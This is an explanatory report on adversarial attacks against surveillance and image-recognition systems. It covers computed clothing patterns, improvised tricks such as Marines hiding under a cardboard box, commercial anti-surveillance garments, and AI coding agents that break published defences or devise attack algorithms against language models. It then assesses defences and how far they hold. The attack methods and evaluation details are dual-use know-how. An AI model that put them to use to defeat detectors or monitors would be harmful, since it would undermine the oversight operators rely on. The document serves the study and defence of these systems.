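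The volunteers in both tests relied on someone who had the model's parameters and a server with four graphics cards. The program computed a separate set of lines for each picture, in up to 10,000 steps. Lines designed for one photograph of a volcano may not work on another, and a person who walks past a camera appears in hundreds of different pictures. Khachaturov and colleagues showed that untrained people can apply a finished design with a pen or tape, but they would still need a specialist to produce it.

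An attack that uses cheap materials can still be hard to design. In Two Six Technologies' *Physical Adversarial Attacks vs The Sim-to-Real Gap*, a specialist in such attacks describes trying to hide a person from a detector with as little duct tape as possible. The specialist had seven colours of tape and a script that placed two-inch squares on the body in an image. That idea and another failed before the specialist found a way to use everyday items. The cup students skipped this stage because they received a working design.

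### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

The best-known case of improvised evasion involved no computed pattern. *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, an article in Task & Purpose, retells it from defence analyst Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was developing a system to warn a squad of soldiers when people approached. A squad of Marines walked around in front of it for six days to provide training data.

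On the seventh day, Phil Root, a DARPA official, turned this into a game. Any Marine who could touch the robot without being detected would win. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two others hid under a cardboard box, and Root recalled hearing them giggle the whole way. Another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked.

Scharre attributes the failure to distributional shift, because the system had been trained on people walking but not on people somersaulting or carrying trees. The Marines needed no knowledge of machine learning to exploit this. Unlike a stranger facing an unfamiliar camera, however, they had experience of concealment, had spent six days with the system, and knew what it had been trained on.

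The story is limited as evidence because it is one official's recollection, and Root gives no figure for how reliably the system detected ordinary walkers on the same day. Six days of film of one squad is also very little training data compared with the large public image collections used to train many detectors. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not show what AI could do in 2023, and developers have had more than three years since then to improve detectors. He expects the general problem to last because a military opponent can keep inventing behaviour that the training data does not include.

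### Whether a box is an adversarial example

What the Marines did counts as an adversarial example only under the broad definition, because they designed the scene in front of the sensor to cause a mistake. The narrow definition covers only small changes to a correctly labelled picture. Gilmer and colleagues defend the broad definition with the example of a stop sign. Researchers have computed stickers that make a classifier misread such signs, but this takes expertise and may not work on the software in a real car. Knocking the sign over requires no such skill and works in any light and from any angle.

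Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by what they have to preserve. Some must make changes that nobody can notice. Some may change a picture visibly as long as its content survives, and others may present anything that doesn't look suspicious to a person. Some only have to deliver a payload, such as a working virus, and some face no restriction at all. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or system in which an attacker would need to make unnoticeable changes, and found no convincing example.

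The Marines only had to approach the robot in person, and no sentry was there to intervene. If a human had been watching, a cardboard box crossing a field would have looked suspicious, and the Marines would have needed a disguise that fooled both the robot and the human. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about checkpoints with both face-recognition software and guards, where an attacker would prefer a high-quality prosthetic mask that fools both to a pattern that fools only the software.

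The Marines' tricks also differ in whether the model made a mistake about the picture. A somersaulting man is plainly visible, so a detector that misses him is wrong, and more training pictures could help it recognise somersaults. A closed box hides the people inside it, so "no person" correctly describes a still picture of the box, even though people are there. More training pictures wouldn't help with this, so the operator would need other information, such as the fact that boxes don't normally move.

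Retraining works better against improvised tricks than against computed patterns. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a procedure that doesn't depend on the defender's model produces a fixed kind of input, so the defender can collect examples and train on them. After the game with the Marines, DARPA could have spent a week filming people under boxes and trained on the footage. An attacker who computes patterns can compute new ones against the retrained model, while one who improvises has to think of another trick, though the Marines apparently thought of several in a day.

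### What attackers do in practice

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers usually use simple tactics. Their paper grew out of a 2022 research seminar where people from industry repeatedly said that real attackers guess. The researchers searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that came from adversarial examples or involved gradients. They then examined three cases from computer security.

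A security company gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from a detector that uses deep learning to recognise phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, and experts had to check them by hand. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers studied a small subset of the rest and found tricks that phishers have used for decades. They published screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

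Facebook's spam filter shows why attacking a model may not be enough. The filter has several layers, each of which combines machine learning with other techniques, and a spammer has to get past all of them. The top layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to probe the system with many queries. Deep learning is used mostly in the bottom layers, which few events reach. The result depends on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer can't easily learn what went wrong.

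The third case is a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could only query, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and submitted its solution last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure an attack's efficiency by the number of queries, which makes the slowest team look the most efficient. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that studies should count human time as well. They found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, of which only three gave a cost in dollars and none measured human effort.

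Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers reach their goals with the method that takes the fewest resources, which is rarely computing gradients. They say this is also why security staff have not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. In 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cited them for the lack of concrete evidence that anyone had used gradients to get past a network intrusion detector.

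This is absence of evidence, and the methods would have missed some attacks. The phishing pages checked by hand were ones the detector was uncertain about. A well-computed attack is meant to produce a confident wrong answer, so it would not have been among them. An incident database contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, and a person who gets past a camera by wearing a patterned shirt leaves little to report. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

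None of the three cases involves cameras, but the same weighing of effort against benefit applies to evading them. Someone who wants to avoid face recognition can cover their face, and someone who wants to avoid a camera can take another street. A computed pattern is worth the trouble where these options fail or attract attention. Computing one for an image takes little computing power. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) contrasts most of computer security, where new attacks come mainly from human ingenuity, with adversarial examples, where simple algorithms such as projected gradient descent break defences far better than any person could. The contest winners used their knowledge of the trade to beat a phishing detector, but an attack on an image can involve adjusting 150,000 pixel values, which nobody could do by intuition.

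### Ready-made code

Much of the code for computing attacks is public. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) is a framework that compares gradient attacks under equal conditions, because each new attack tends to look better than its predecessors in its inventors' own tests. It is meant for researchers, but it can also help a newcomer choose an effective attack without understanding how the attack works.

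Getting research code to run can be harder than choosing it. For *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues collected 211 papers that proposed defences against adversarial examples and had public code. After a few hours' work on each, they could reproduce only 46, usually because of outdated software libraries and missing instructions. Popular attack programs are probably better maintained than these defences, but a beginner would get stuck sooner than these researchers, who are among the most experienced in the field.

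Even a working program usually produces only an altered image file. Someone who wants to wear the result still has to simulate folds, distance and light, then print the pattern and test it. Borsukiewicz and colleagues (2026) cite the difficulty of reproducing special clothes and glasses as a reason to look for simpler designs that people can put on their faces. They also note that modern face recognition uses the whole face and still works well when someone hides the most informative parts, so a few marks in the right place are unlikely to be enough.

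### Clothing on sale

People who can't make an adversarial pattern can buy one. Kate Rose, who designs the Adversarial Fashion range, told Digital Trends that customers need no expertise because "you can just buy a shirt". She describes herself as someone with basic skills and some curiosity who taught herself how recognition systems work. The buyer's remaining difficulty is finding out whether the shirt works.

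How well the knitwear of the Italian company Cap_able evades detection depends heavily on the test. Its founder, Rachele Didero, gave a success rate of about 60% against YOLO in The Record's *Facial recognition's latest foe*. A reviewer for Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* found that the garments easily evaded person detection on an Imou surveillance camera but did not fool a program that recognises body poses. In Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion*, the face-recognition company NtechLab says its software found every face in Cap_able's promotional video.

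NtechLab has a commercial interest in that result, but the findings are compatible. A person detector, a pose estimator and a face detector are different models that use different parts of the image. Knitwear that makes a person detector fail leaves the face uncovered, so a face detector can still find it.

The most publicised recent product is noRecognition, by the security specialist Bill Swearingen. He presented it at the Def Con hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2026, with a Toyota Yaris covered in one of his patterns. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) reports that the car fooled surveillance cameras in a demonstration, and that Swearingen says his patterns have defeated 11 open-source algorithms. The article concludes that they can therefore fool Flock's roadside cameras, Axon's police body cameras and devices that run Clearview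 AI's face recognition. That doesn't follow, because patterns often fail on models they weren't designed for.

Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that he had beaten every model he tested but was still looking for one pattern that works across many of them at once. The claim about 11 algorithms therefore doesn't mean that one shirt defeats them all. A customer can wear only one shirt at a time and usually doesn't know which model is behind the camera, so defeating 11 models with 11 different patterns is a much smaller achievement than defeating all of them with one.

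Swearingen did most of the testing on a computer. Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026) describes the procedure as it stood in June. He started with pictures of people in plain clothes, replaced the clothes with a generated pattern, and checked how the models responded. Testing printed fabric in front of real cameras was still a goal. By August he had run about 31 million tests, according to TechSpot.

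Running 31 million tests will produce apparent successes by chance. If a worthless pattern had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a detector miss the person in one particular picture, that many tests would yield about 3,100 such misses. A pattern found this way has to succeed again on new pictures, and then on cloth.

hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), an amateur-radio blog's summary of the project's research page, suggests that Swearingen takes some of these precautions. It describes tests on people who did not appear in the design stage, and a comparison with plain black clothing that covers the same area. In simulation, full-body patterns evaded a detector taken from the software of a commercial camera in 148 of 240 trials, or 61.7%. The blog doesn't give the rate for black clothing in that test, so it is unclear how much the pattern itself contributed. If the figure is right, it is close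 to what Didero reports for her knitwear, and it would probably fall on real fabric.

| Product | Tested against | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap_able knitwear | YOLO | The maker | About 60% success |
| Cap_able knitwear | An Imou surveillance camera | A Mozilla Foundation reviewer | Evaded detection |
| Cap_able knitwear | Pose-recognition software | The same reviewer | Did not evade it |
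| Cap_able knitwear | NtechLab's face software | NtechLab | Every face found |
| noRecognition patterns | 11 open-source models | The maker | Each model defeated, with no single pattern for all |
| noRecognition patterns | A commercial camera's detector, in simulation | The maker | 61.7% success |
| Car with a noRecognition pattern | Surveillance cameras at Def Con | The maker | Success reported, without a rate |

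The independent results in this table cover only the knitwear, and they are mixed. There is already demand despite the limited evidence. Swearingen asked for $5,000 on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and had raised more than $130,000 by 31 August, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*.

In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) suspects that most of these products are "security theater". He argues that nobody should trust them without serious testing, and that even a tested design may stop working when the operator updates the software. A buyer cannot tell when this happens, because a camera gives no sign that it has recognised someone.

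Good tests would also cover different kinds of customers. VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020) reports that Albert and colleagues recommend varying the wearers' height, weight and body shape and including people who use mobility aids. No published figures for Cap_able or noRecognition break results down this way. A low success rate may not matter to the people who buy such clothes as a visible protest against surveillance.

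### Help from AI

AI agents, which write and run code on their own, could do some of the work that needs specialists. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure how well they do it. An agent receives the code of a defended image classifier and 1,000 pictures, and has to alter the pictures without changing any pixel value by more than a fixed amount. It succeeds if the classifier's accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on the originals. The test includes 51 defences with code written either by the researchers who developed them, which is often untidy, or by other programmers. Another 24 come from a course for students, which presents them in clean, simple code.

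| Agent | Exercise-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Sonnet results date from March 2025, and Carlini and colleagues added the other two in the July version. The best score on real defences therefore rose from 21% to 37% in four months, although part of the gain came from combining agents.

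The agents failed mostly at ordinary programming. Carlini and colleagues divided the task into four steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first step, running the classifier in a usable form, for 31 of the 51 real defences. It computed a gradient for 22, carried out a single-step attack on 13 and completed the full attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Coding agents have improved a great deal since mid-2025 and have learned to avoid these kinds of errors, so the scores probably understate what the models of late 2026 can do.

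Even then, an attempt cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, but experts had to set up the agents. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The scores in the table come from a system that Carlini and colleagues built for this task, which follows the steps a human expert would take.

AI agents have also begun to devise attack methods. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents whose attack algorithms against language models outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The agents did much worse without a library of earlier methods to build on. The experiment did not include vision systems.

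In both studies the agents had full access to the models they attacked. Someone who wants to hide from a street camera rarely has that access, even with a capable AI assistant. The assistant could choose a public detector as a surrogate, write the code and produce a design to print on a shirt, which are most of the steps a low-skill adversary could not do before. It couldn't tell them whether the shirt would work on the camera in their street. Neither study tested whether an untrained person could produce such a design with an agent's help.

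## Defences and how far they hold

A copied or bought pattern may fail because the operator has prepared the detector for it. This usually involves adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on attacked images. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that stronger attacks have broken every other kind of empirical defence (one supported by tests rather than a proof). Operators can also add safeguards around the model, such as a second sensor or a human reviewer. Some of these work against disguises that an adversarially trained model would miss.

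### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the loss L small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss small even after the worst permitted change to each image:

min over θ of Σᵢ ( max over δᵢ of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ), where no entry of δᵢ exceeds ε

Here xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ its correct label and δᵢ the change. The inner maximisation is an attack, usually projected gradient descent. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. The two alternate because an attack on the old parameters may stop working once training changes them. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the result depends on how close the attack comes to the worst case.

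Each step of the attack needs its own pass through the network and back, so training with a ten-step attack takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, give a range of 3 to 30 times. They reduced the computation by doing most of the training on pictures of 112 by 112 pixels with a single-step attack, then finishing briefly at 224 by 224 pixels with three steps. On a medium-sized network, using the smaller pictures cut computation by three quarters. Clean accuracy fell from 75.5% to 73.0%, and robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%.

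The strength of the training attack also affects accuracy. When the same network finished training with one attack step instead of three, its clean accuracy was 2 points higher and its robust accuracy was 1.9 points lower.

The developer has to choose in advance which changes to an image the defence will cover, and it protects only partly against other kinds. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of research on robustness testing, cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Under the worst attack, the models did worse than random guessing.

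### The price in ordinary accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning. The table shows the most robust model on each of the four benchmark tracks. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. One track limits the total change to an image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1.

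| Images | Permitted change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in total | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

On the first track, an attacker who starts from a correctly classified picture succeeds against the robust model about one time in five. The same attacker would almost always succeed against an ordinary model. But the robust model makes more mistakes on unaltered pictures, so its operator has to deal with more errors in daily use.

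Whether it is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an attack always fools the ordinary model and every mistake is equally bad. If robustness costs c points of clean accuracy and leaves a robust accuracy of r, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall once the share of attacked pictures exceeds

c / (c + r)

That share is 7% for the first row of the table, 16% for ImageNet and 32% for CIFAR-100. Few systems face attacks that often, so the usual reason to use adversarial training is that some mistakes are much worse than others.

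Part of the gap arises because the best ordinary models also have better designs. When Bunzel compared models of exactly the same design, the robust ones were on average 4.0 to 14.0 points less accurate, depending on the track. Bunzel's wider comparison, which also includes models of similar design, gives a loss of up to 17.5 points. That figure, for CIFAR-100, may be too high because the baseline for the track's best model appears to be a CIFAR-10 result. Two robust models beat their baselines by about 0.4 points each, but robust models were less accurate on average on every track.

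This cost fits the account of adversarial examples as useful but fragile features, which a robust model has to give up.

Bunzel's figures come from a public leaderboard that omits some stronger results and whose newest model dates from 2024. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on more than a billion images and reached a robust accuracy of 71.0% on ImageNet at 4/255. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports 71.54% for a model trained with computer-generated images, the highest ImageNet figure among these results. The standard test uses 5,000 images, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

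On CIFAR-10, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, reported about 78% accuracy under AutoAttack by combining a new defence with light adversarial training. The defence without adversarial training did far worse against attacks designed for it. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, still describe robustness as unsolved even on CIFAR-10.

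### What larger models and more data have bought

Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, has benefited from scale. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that adversarial training from scratch on web-scale data made a CLIP-style model about 20% more robust on ImageNet than the previous best. Earlier developers had only fine-tuned models that were already trained.

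McDonald and colleagues compared three versions of LLaVA, a public model that answers questions about pictures. On one set of questions about attacked pictures, the ordinary version scored 0%, a version with a lightly hardened image encoder scored 23%, and the version by Wang, Xie and colleagues scored 61%.

More data without attacked images has bought less. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models whose developers had trained them on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks were visible changes such as semi-transparent shapes, blur and pasted objects, and nobody had computed them against a particular model. With N training images, the average attack success rate in percent was roughly

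55.5 − 3.16 · log₁₀(N)

This gives a failure rate of 36% for the smallest collection and 23% for the largest, which is about 18,000 times bigger. Making a model ten times larger reduced the rate by 13.4 points, compared with 3.2 points for ten times the data. Larger models also tended to have more data, so neither figure isolates the effect of size or data alone. The best model, DINOv2-G, failed 10.3% of the time. Some models with about 155 times as much data came close but did not match it, which suggests that choosing pictures well matters more than having many of them.

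These results provide little evidence about computed attacks, which size alone has not stopped. In August 2026, a transfer attack by Jia and colleagues still succeeded about two-thirds of the time against five recent commercial models.

Another defence is to let a model reason for longer before it answers. McDonald and colleagues cite a test of OpenAI's o1 in which more reasoning lowered the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%. In their own tests, extra reasoning helped much more once they had hardened the image encoder. They argue that this is because a model can apply its instructions to an attacked picture only if it already represents the picture fairly accurately. Reasoning can therefore supplement adversarial training but not replace it.

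### Why so many defences failed

Most attacks follow the gradient, so a defence can appear strong by making the gradient useless, which is called gradient masking. The defence may add randomness, so that the gradient points in a different direction each time, or produce scores so extreme that the gradient rounds to zero. Adversarial examples still exist close to the original image, but the attack no longer finds them.

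An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. If one component blocks the gradient, the attacker replaces it with a smoother substitute, computes the attack on the altered model and tries the result on the real one. If the defence uses randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, much as designers of adversarial clothing patterns average over many views.

Developers have often tested their own defences less thoroughly than this. Talluri reports that when Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models in 2020, robust accuracy was lower than reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. Another defence, diffusion purification, adds noise to an image and has an image generator remove it, in the hope of removing the perturbation too. According to Talluri, its apparent robustness fell sharply once researchers computed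 the gradient through the generator correctly and sampled enough of its random outcomes.

### One defence through two evaluations

The defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan looked more promising than most. It copies each picture at several resolutions, adds noise, small shifts and colour changes to the copies, and gives them all to the classifier at once. The inspiration was the human eye, which constantly moves and sees most of a scene blurred.

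The defence also uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack makes the final layer classify an image of a dog as a car, many earlier layers still represent it as a dog, so they attached a small classifier to each of several layers and combined the answers.

A plain average of the layers' scores would be easy to manipulate. Suppose five layers each give "dog" a score of 3 and "car" a score of 1, and an attacker raises one layer's "car" score to 30. The average for "car" is then 6.8, so "car" wins, but the medians are still 3 for "dog" and 1 for "car". The defence uses a more elaborate version of the median, called CrossMax, which first adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes the median or a similar middle-ranking value.

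Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, without adversarial training. When they changed pictures to raise the model's score for a class, the changes looked like that class to a person. This seemed to rule out gradient masking, because the gradients appeared to be meaningful.

In November 2024, Jie Zhang and three colleagues reported an adaptive attack that reduced the defence's accuracy to almost zero. Their code had a mistake, which Fort (2025) describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in rounds, and each round measured the limit of 8 brightness steps from the previous round's output instead of the original picture. The total change was about 16 steps after two rounds and 31 after four, and could reach 160 after twenty, which would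 leave little of the picture.

The researchers acknowledged the mistake and evaluated the defence again with Christian Schlarmann, Croce and Hein, who had tested it separately. They first checked the original test by altering the model to guarantee that every picture had an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found only 60% of these examples, so it was too weak to show that the defence worked. They then built an attack in stages, using 100 pictures from each collection. In the table, AutoAttack is the original test. The staged attack starts with projected gradient descent, and each of the next three rows adds something to it. The last row combines the finished attack with a second one.

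| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a copy with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Better of two adaptive attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

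The largest single drop in accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax while computing the attack. When CrossMax was put back, these attacks worked better than attacks computed against the complete defence. Real robustness would have stopped them, so CrossMax had mostly been hiding the gradient. Every technique in the attack already existed, and AI agents can now carry out some attacks of this kind.

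The evaluation used the public version of the defence, which is weaker than the version for which 72% was claimed. Fort tested a stronger version with a correctly limited attack and measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. That is better than 13.6% but less than half of the original 48%. The best adversarially trained model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 44.78%.

Fort also questions whether every successful attack is a failure of the model. At a lecture, he showed two attacked pictures on which the model had changed its answer from "house" to "road" and from "sea" to "mountain". Given a short list of possible answers, the audience mostly agreed with the model. If people also see a road, the attack has changed what the picture shows. This evidence is weak because it rests on two pictures and a short list of answers, and Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues found that only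 some of their perturbations looked like anything recognisable.

They now recommend saving the attacked pictures and checking them with a separate program, which would have caught the mistake. A published robust accuracy can be too high because the attack was weak, or too low because the attack exceeded its stated limits.

### Guarantees from random noise

Certified defences avoid this contest by proving that no attack within a stated limit can change the answer. The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues put on a firm mathematical footing in 2019. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh random noise to each and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common label has probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂, no change with a total size below

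R = (σ / 2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

can alter the result. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With σ at 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The guarantee holds because a small change to the picture can't change the vote much. The change shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount, and if that shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new copies cover mostly the same range. In this example, the most common label keeps a probability of at least 50% until the total change reaches 1.16.

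If the attacker changes all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture equally, a total of 1.16 allows each to move by

1.16 / √150,528 ≈ 0.003

which is about three quarters of one brightness step out of 255. An attack that moves every value by 8 steps has a total size of 12.2, about ten times the guaranteed radius. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels that changes each value by half the brightness range has a total size of 43. The smoothed classifier may still get such pictures right, but nothing guarantees it.

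More noise would increase the radius if the probabilities stayed the same, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise. The number of copies also limits the radius, because the system can only estimate p₁ from the votes. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, the operator can be 99.9% confident only that p₁ is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of 1.23. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius would be 1.9. Even with 1,000 copies per image, a camera that records 30 images a second would need 30,000 classifications a second.

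Other certified methods analyse the network and compute a limit on how much its scores can change. The software for this can also have bugs, and Talluri cites a test that found some in three established programs. A certificate shows only that the label is stable. If two Marines hide in a cardboard box and a classifier labels it "box", smoothing can still certify that label.

### Defences against patches and clothing

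Patches need a different kind of guarantee, since they change a few pixels a great deal. In 2020, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed letting a classifier see only one narrow vertical band of the picture at a time, with each band casting a vote. A patch m pixels wide can touch at most

m + b − 1

bands of width b. Each band it touches might take a vote from the correct label and give it to the runner-up, so the result is safe if the correct label leads by more than twice this number. With 224 bands, each 19 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide touches at most 50, and a lead of more than 100 votes is enough.

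This works for a small sticker on a large object. But a patterned outfit on a person who is 80 pixels wide in the image can touch 98 bands, so the guarantee needs a lead of more than 196 votes out of 224. The remaining bands show only the background and contain no evidence of a person. Any defence that discards the suspicious part of an image has this problem when that part is the person.

Defences without a guarantee usually try to find the patch and blank it out or blur it. Some look for areas with unusually dense detail, and others train a second network to recognise patches. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* that these methods do worse against patterns that cover a whole garment, because there is no compact square to find. An attacker who knows the defence can also design a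 patch that it fails to detect.

One proposed defence looks for strong contrast at several levels of detail, first by comparing neighbouring pixels, then by averaging pixels into larger and larger blocks and comparing neighbouring blocks at each size. The software blurs the picture wherever the contrast exceeds a threshold at any level, and an adversarially trained detector then examines the result. The two parts complement each other because an attacker who lowers the contrast to avoid the blurring has a weaker pattern to use against the detector.

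Against attacks designed with knowledge of the defence, average precision was 21.73% better than with earlier defences. This is a real advance, particularly because the test included adversarial clothing. Zhang, Chang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary clothing can also have strong contrast, so the threshold has to distinguish it from adversarial clothing. Their initial comparison of contrast levels used only 16 ordinary image samples. Plain cardboard has little contrast, so the method should leave it unblurred, and blurring a box would not reveal the person inside anyway.

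### Several scales and several sensors

Zhang and colleagues at RAND recommend examining each picture at several scales, with a separate model for each scale, and combining the results. A printed pattern works only while the camera can resolve its details, so a pattern that fools one model should fail on others. If this takes too many resources, they suggest using a single model that recognises targets at the smallest possible size, which would force the attacker to use very large patches.

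An attack on the image data can get round this. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, used recordings of military and civilian vehicles taken from 1,000 to 4,500 metres away. With full knowledge of the detector, they computed a single faint perturbation that changed each pixel value by at most 8 steps, and added it to every frame. They designed it on vehicles at 1,500 metres, but it still typically reduced the detector's average precision by more than 95% at the other distances.

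The two findings are compatible because a patch on a vehicle shrinks in the picture as the vehicle gets further away, whereas an overlay on the whole frame stays the same size. To apply the overlay, an attacker needs access to the camera or its data stream, which van Lier and colleagues consider unlikely in a well-protected military system. Using several scales therefore works well against printed patterns with fine detail but poorly against an intruder in the network, and it does not help against a cardboard box, because the box's appearance is the same at every scale.

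The benefit of using several sensors depends on how the system combines them. Suppose a disguise escapes the camera 80% of the time and the radar 20% of the time, and the two fail independently. If either sensor can raise an alarm, the disguise escapes detection only 16% of the time. If both must detect it to raise an alarm, it escapes 84% of the time, more often than with the camera alone. Operators who require both detections to avoid false alarms therefore make evasion easier.

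An attack that fools one sensor can also prompt an operator to check with another. Zhang and colleagues at RAND simulated small metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images. Reflectors on the centre of each vehicle lowered a detector's average precision from 57% to 32%, while reflectors at random positions had no effect. But each reflector appears as a bright spot, which might prompt the operator to send a camera to the area.

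Adding other kinds of sensor is a strong defence against patterns made to fool only one kind, although the clothing by Zhu and colleagues shows that an attacker can prepare for both a visible-light and a thermal camera. Extra sensors may also help detect a person hiding in a cardboard box. A thermal camera may show little, because cardboard blocks much of the person's body heat, but radar waves pass through dry cardboard, and a radar that measures movement could detect someone crawling inside.

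### Tracking and retraining

Tracking links detections from successive images, so the software can follow someone the detector finds only some of the time. It works well against adversarial patterns that often fail, as those on most of the tested clothing do. Tracking can't begin until the detector has found the person once, and a long run of misses can break the track. Software that reports any moving object, whatever its label, would detect a box crossing a field, but it would also report foxes and windblown bags.

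Retraining removes a weakness after someone has discovered it. Zhang and colleagues at RAND compare this to electronic warfare in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radio and radar. The advantage went to whoever noticed first that a device no longer worked and replaced it fastest. They estimate that developing a countermeasure to an attack on an AI system would take days to weeks, and distributing new software only hours. They can't estimate how long it would take to notice the attack, because that depends on luck and on how often someone checks.

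Their radar experiment shows how well retraining can work against a known trick. After training on vehicles with reflectors, the detector's average precision on such vehicles rose from 32% to 56%, almost as high as without reflectors. Zimmerli and colleagues found a limit when they trained networks on photographs overlaid with semi-transparent shapes. The networks learned to cope with new arrangements of the shapes, but not with new colours.

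Rapid retraining is most useful against a shirt that thousands of people have bought or a trick that spreads by word of mouth. It is less useful against newly computed patterns, and it helps against someone hiding in a cardboard box only if the model works on video or raises an alarm at every box.

### Human review

A human reviewer can often correct the model immediately by looking at the picture. Faint perturbations hardly affect someone with time to look, and a patterned shirt doesn't hide its wearer from a reviewer. Reviewers can also reject decoys and other false positives. Someone watching the video would probably also be suspicious of a walking cardboard box.

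But reviewers see only what reaches them. In the scenario that Zhang and colleagues at RAND examine, people can inspect only a small part of the incoming material, so they check the model's positive detections. If the model misses a share m of the targets and the reviewer wrongly rejects a share h of those it reports, the total share missed is

m + (1 − m) · h

Even a perfect reviewer (h = 0) can't bring this below m. If a coat hides its wearer in 80% of images, nobody reviews those images, and nobody reviews images in which the model detects only a box. This kind of review prevents false alarms but doesn't catch successful evasion.

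Spot checks of discarded images can find some of the objects that the model missed without anyone noticing. Suppose the model has discarded 100,000 images, and 80 of them show a hidden vehicle. A reviewer who checks a random 1% will find fewer than one of the 80 on average, but has a 55% chance of finding at least one. Finding one may be enough to reveal the trick and start retraining.

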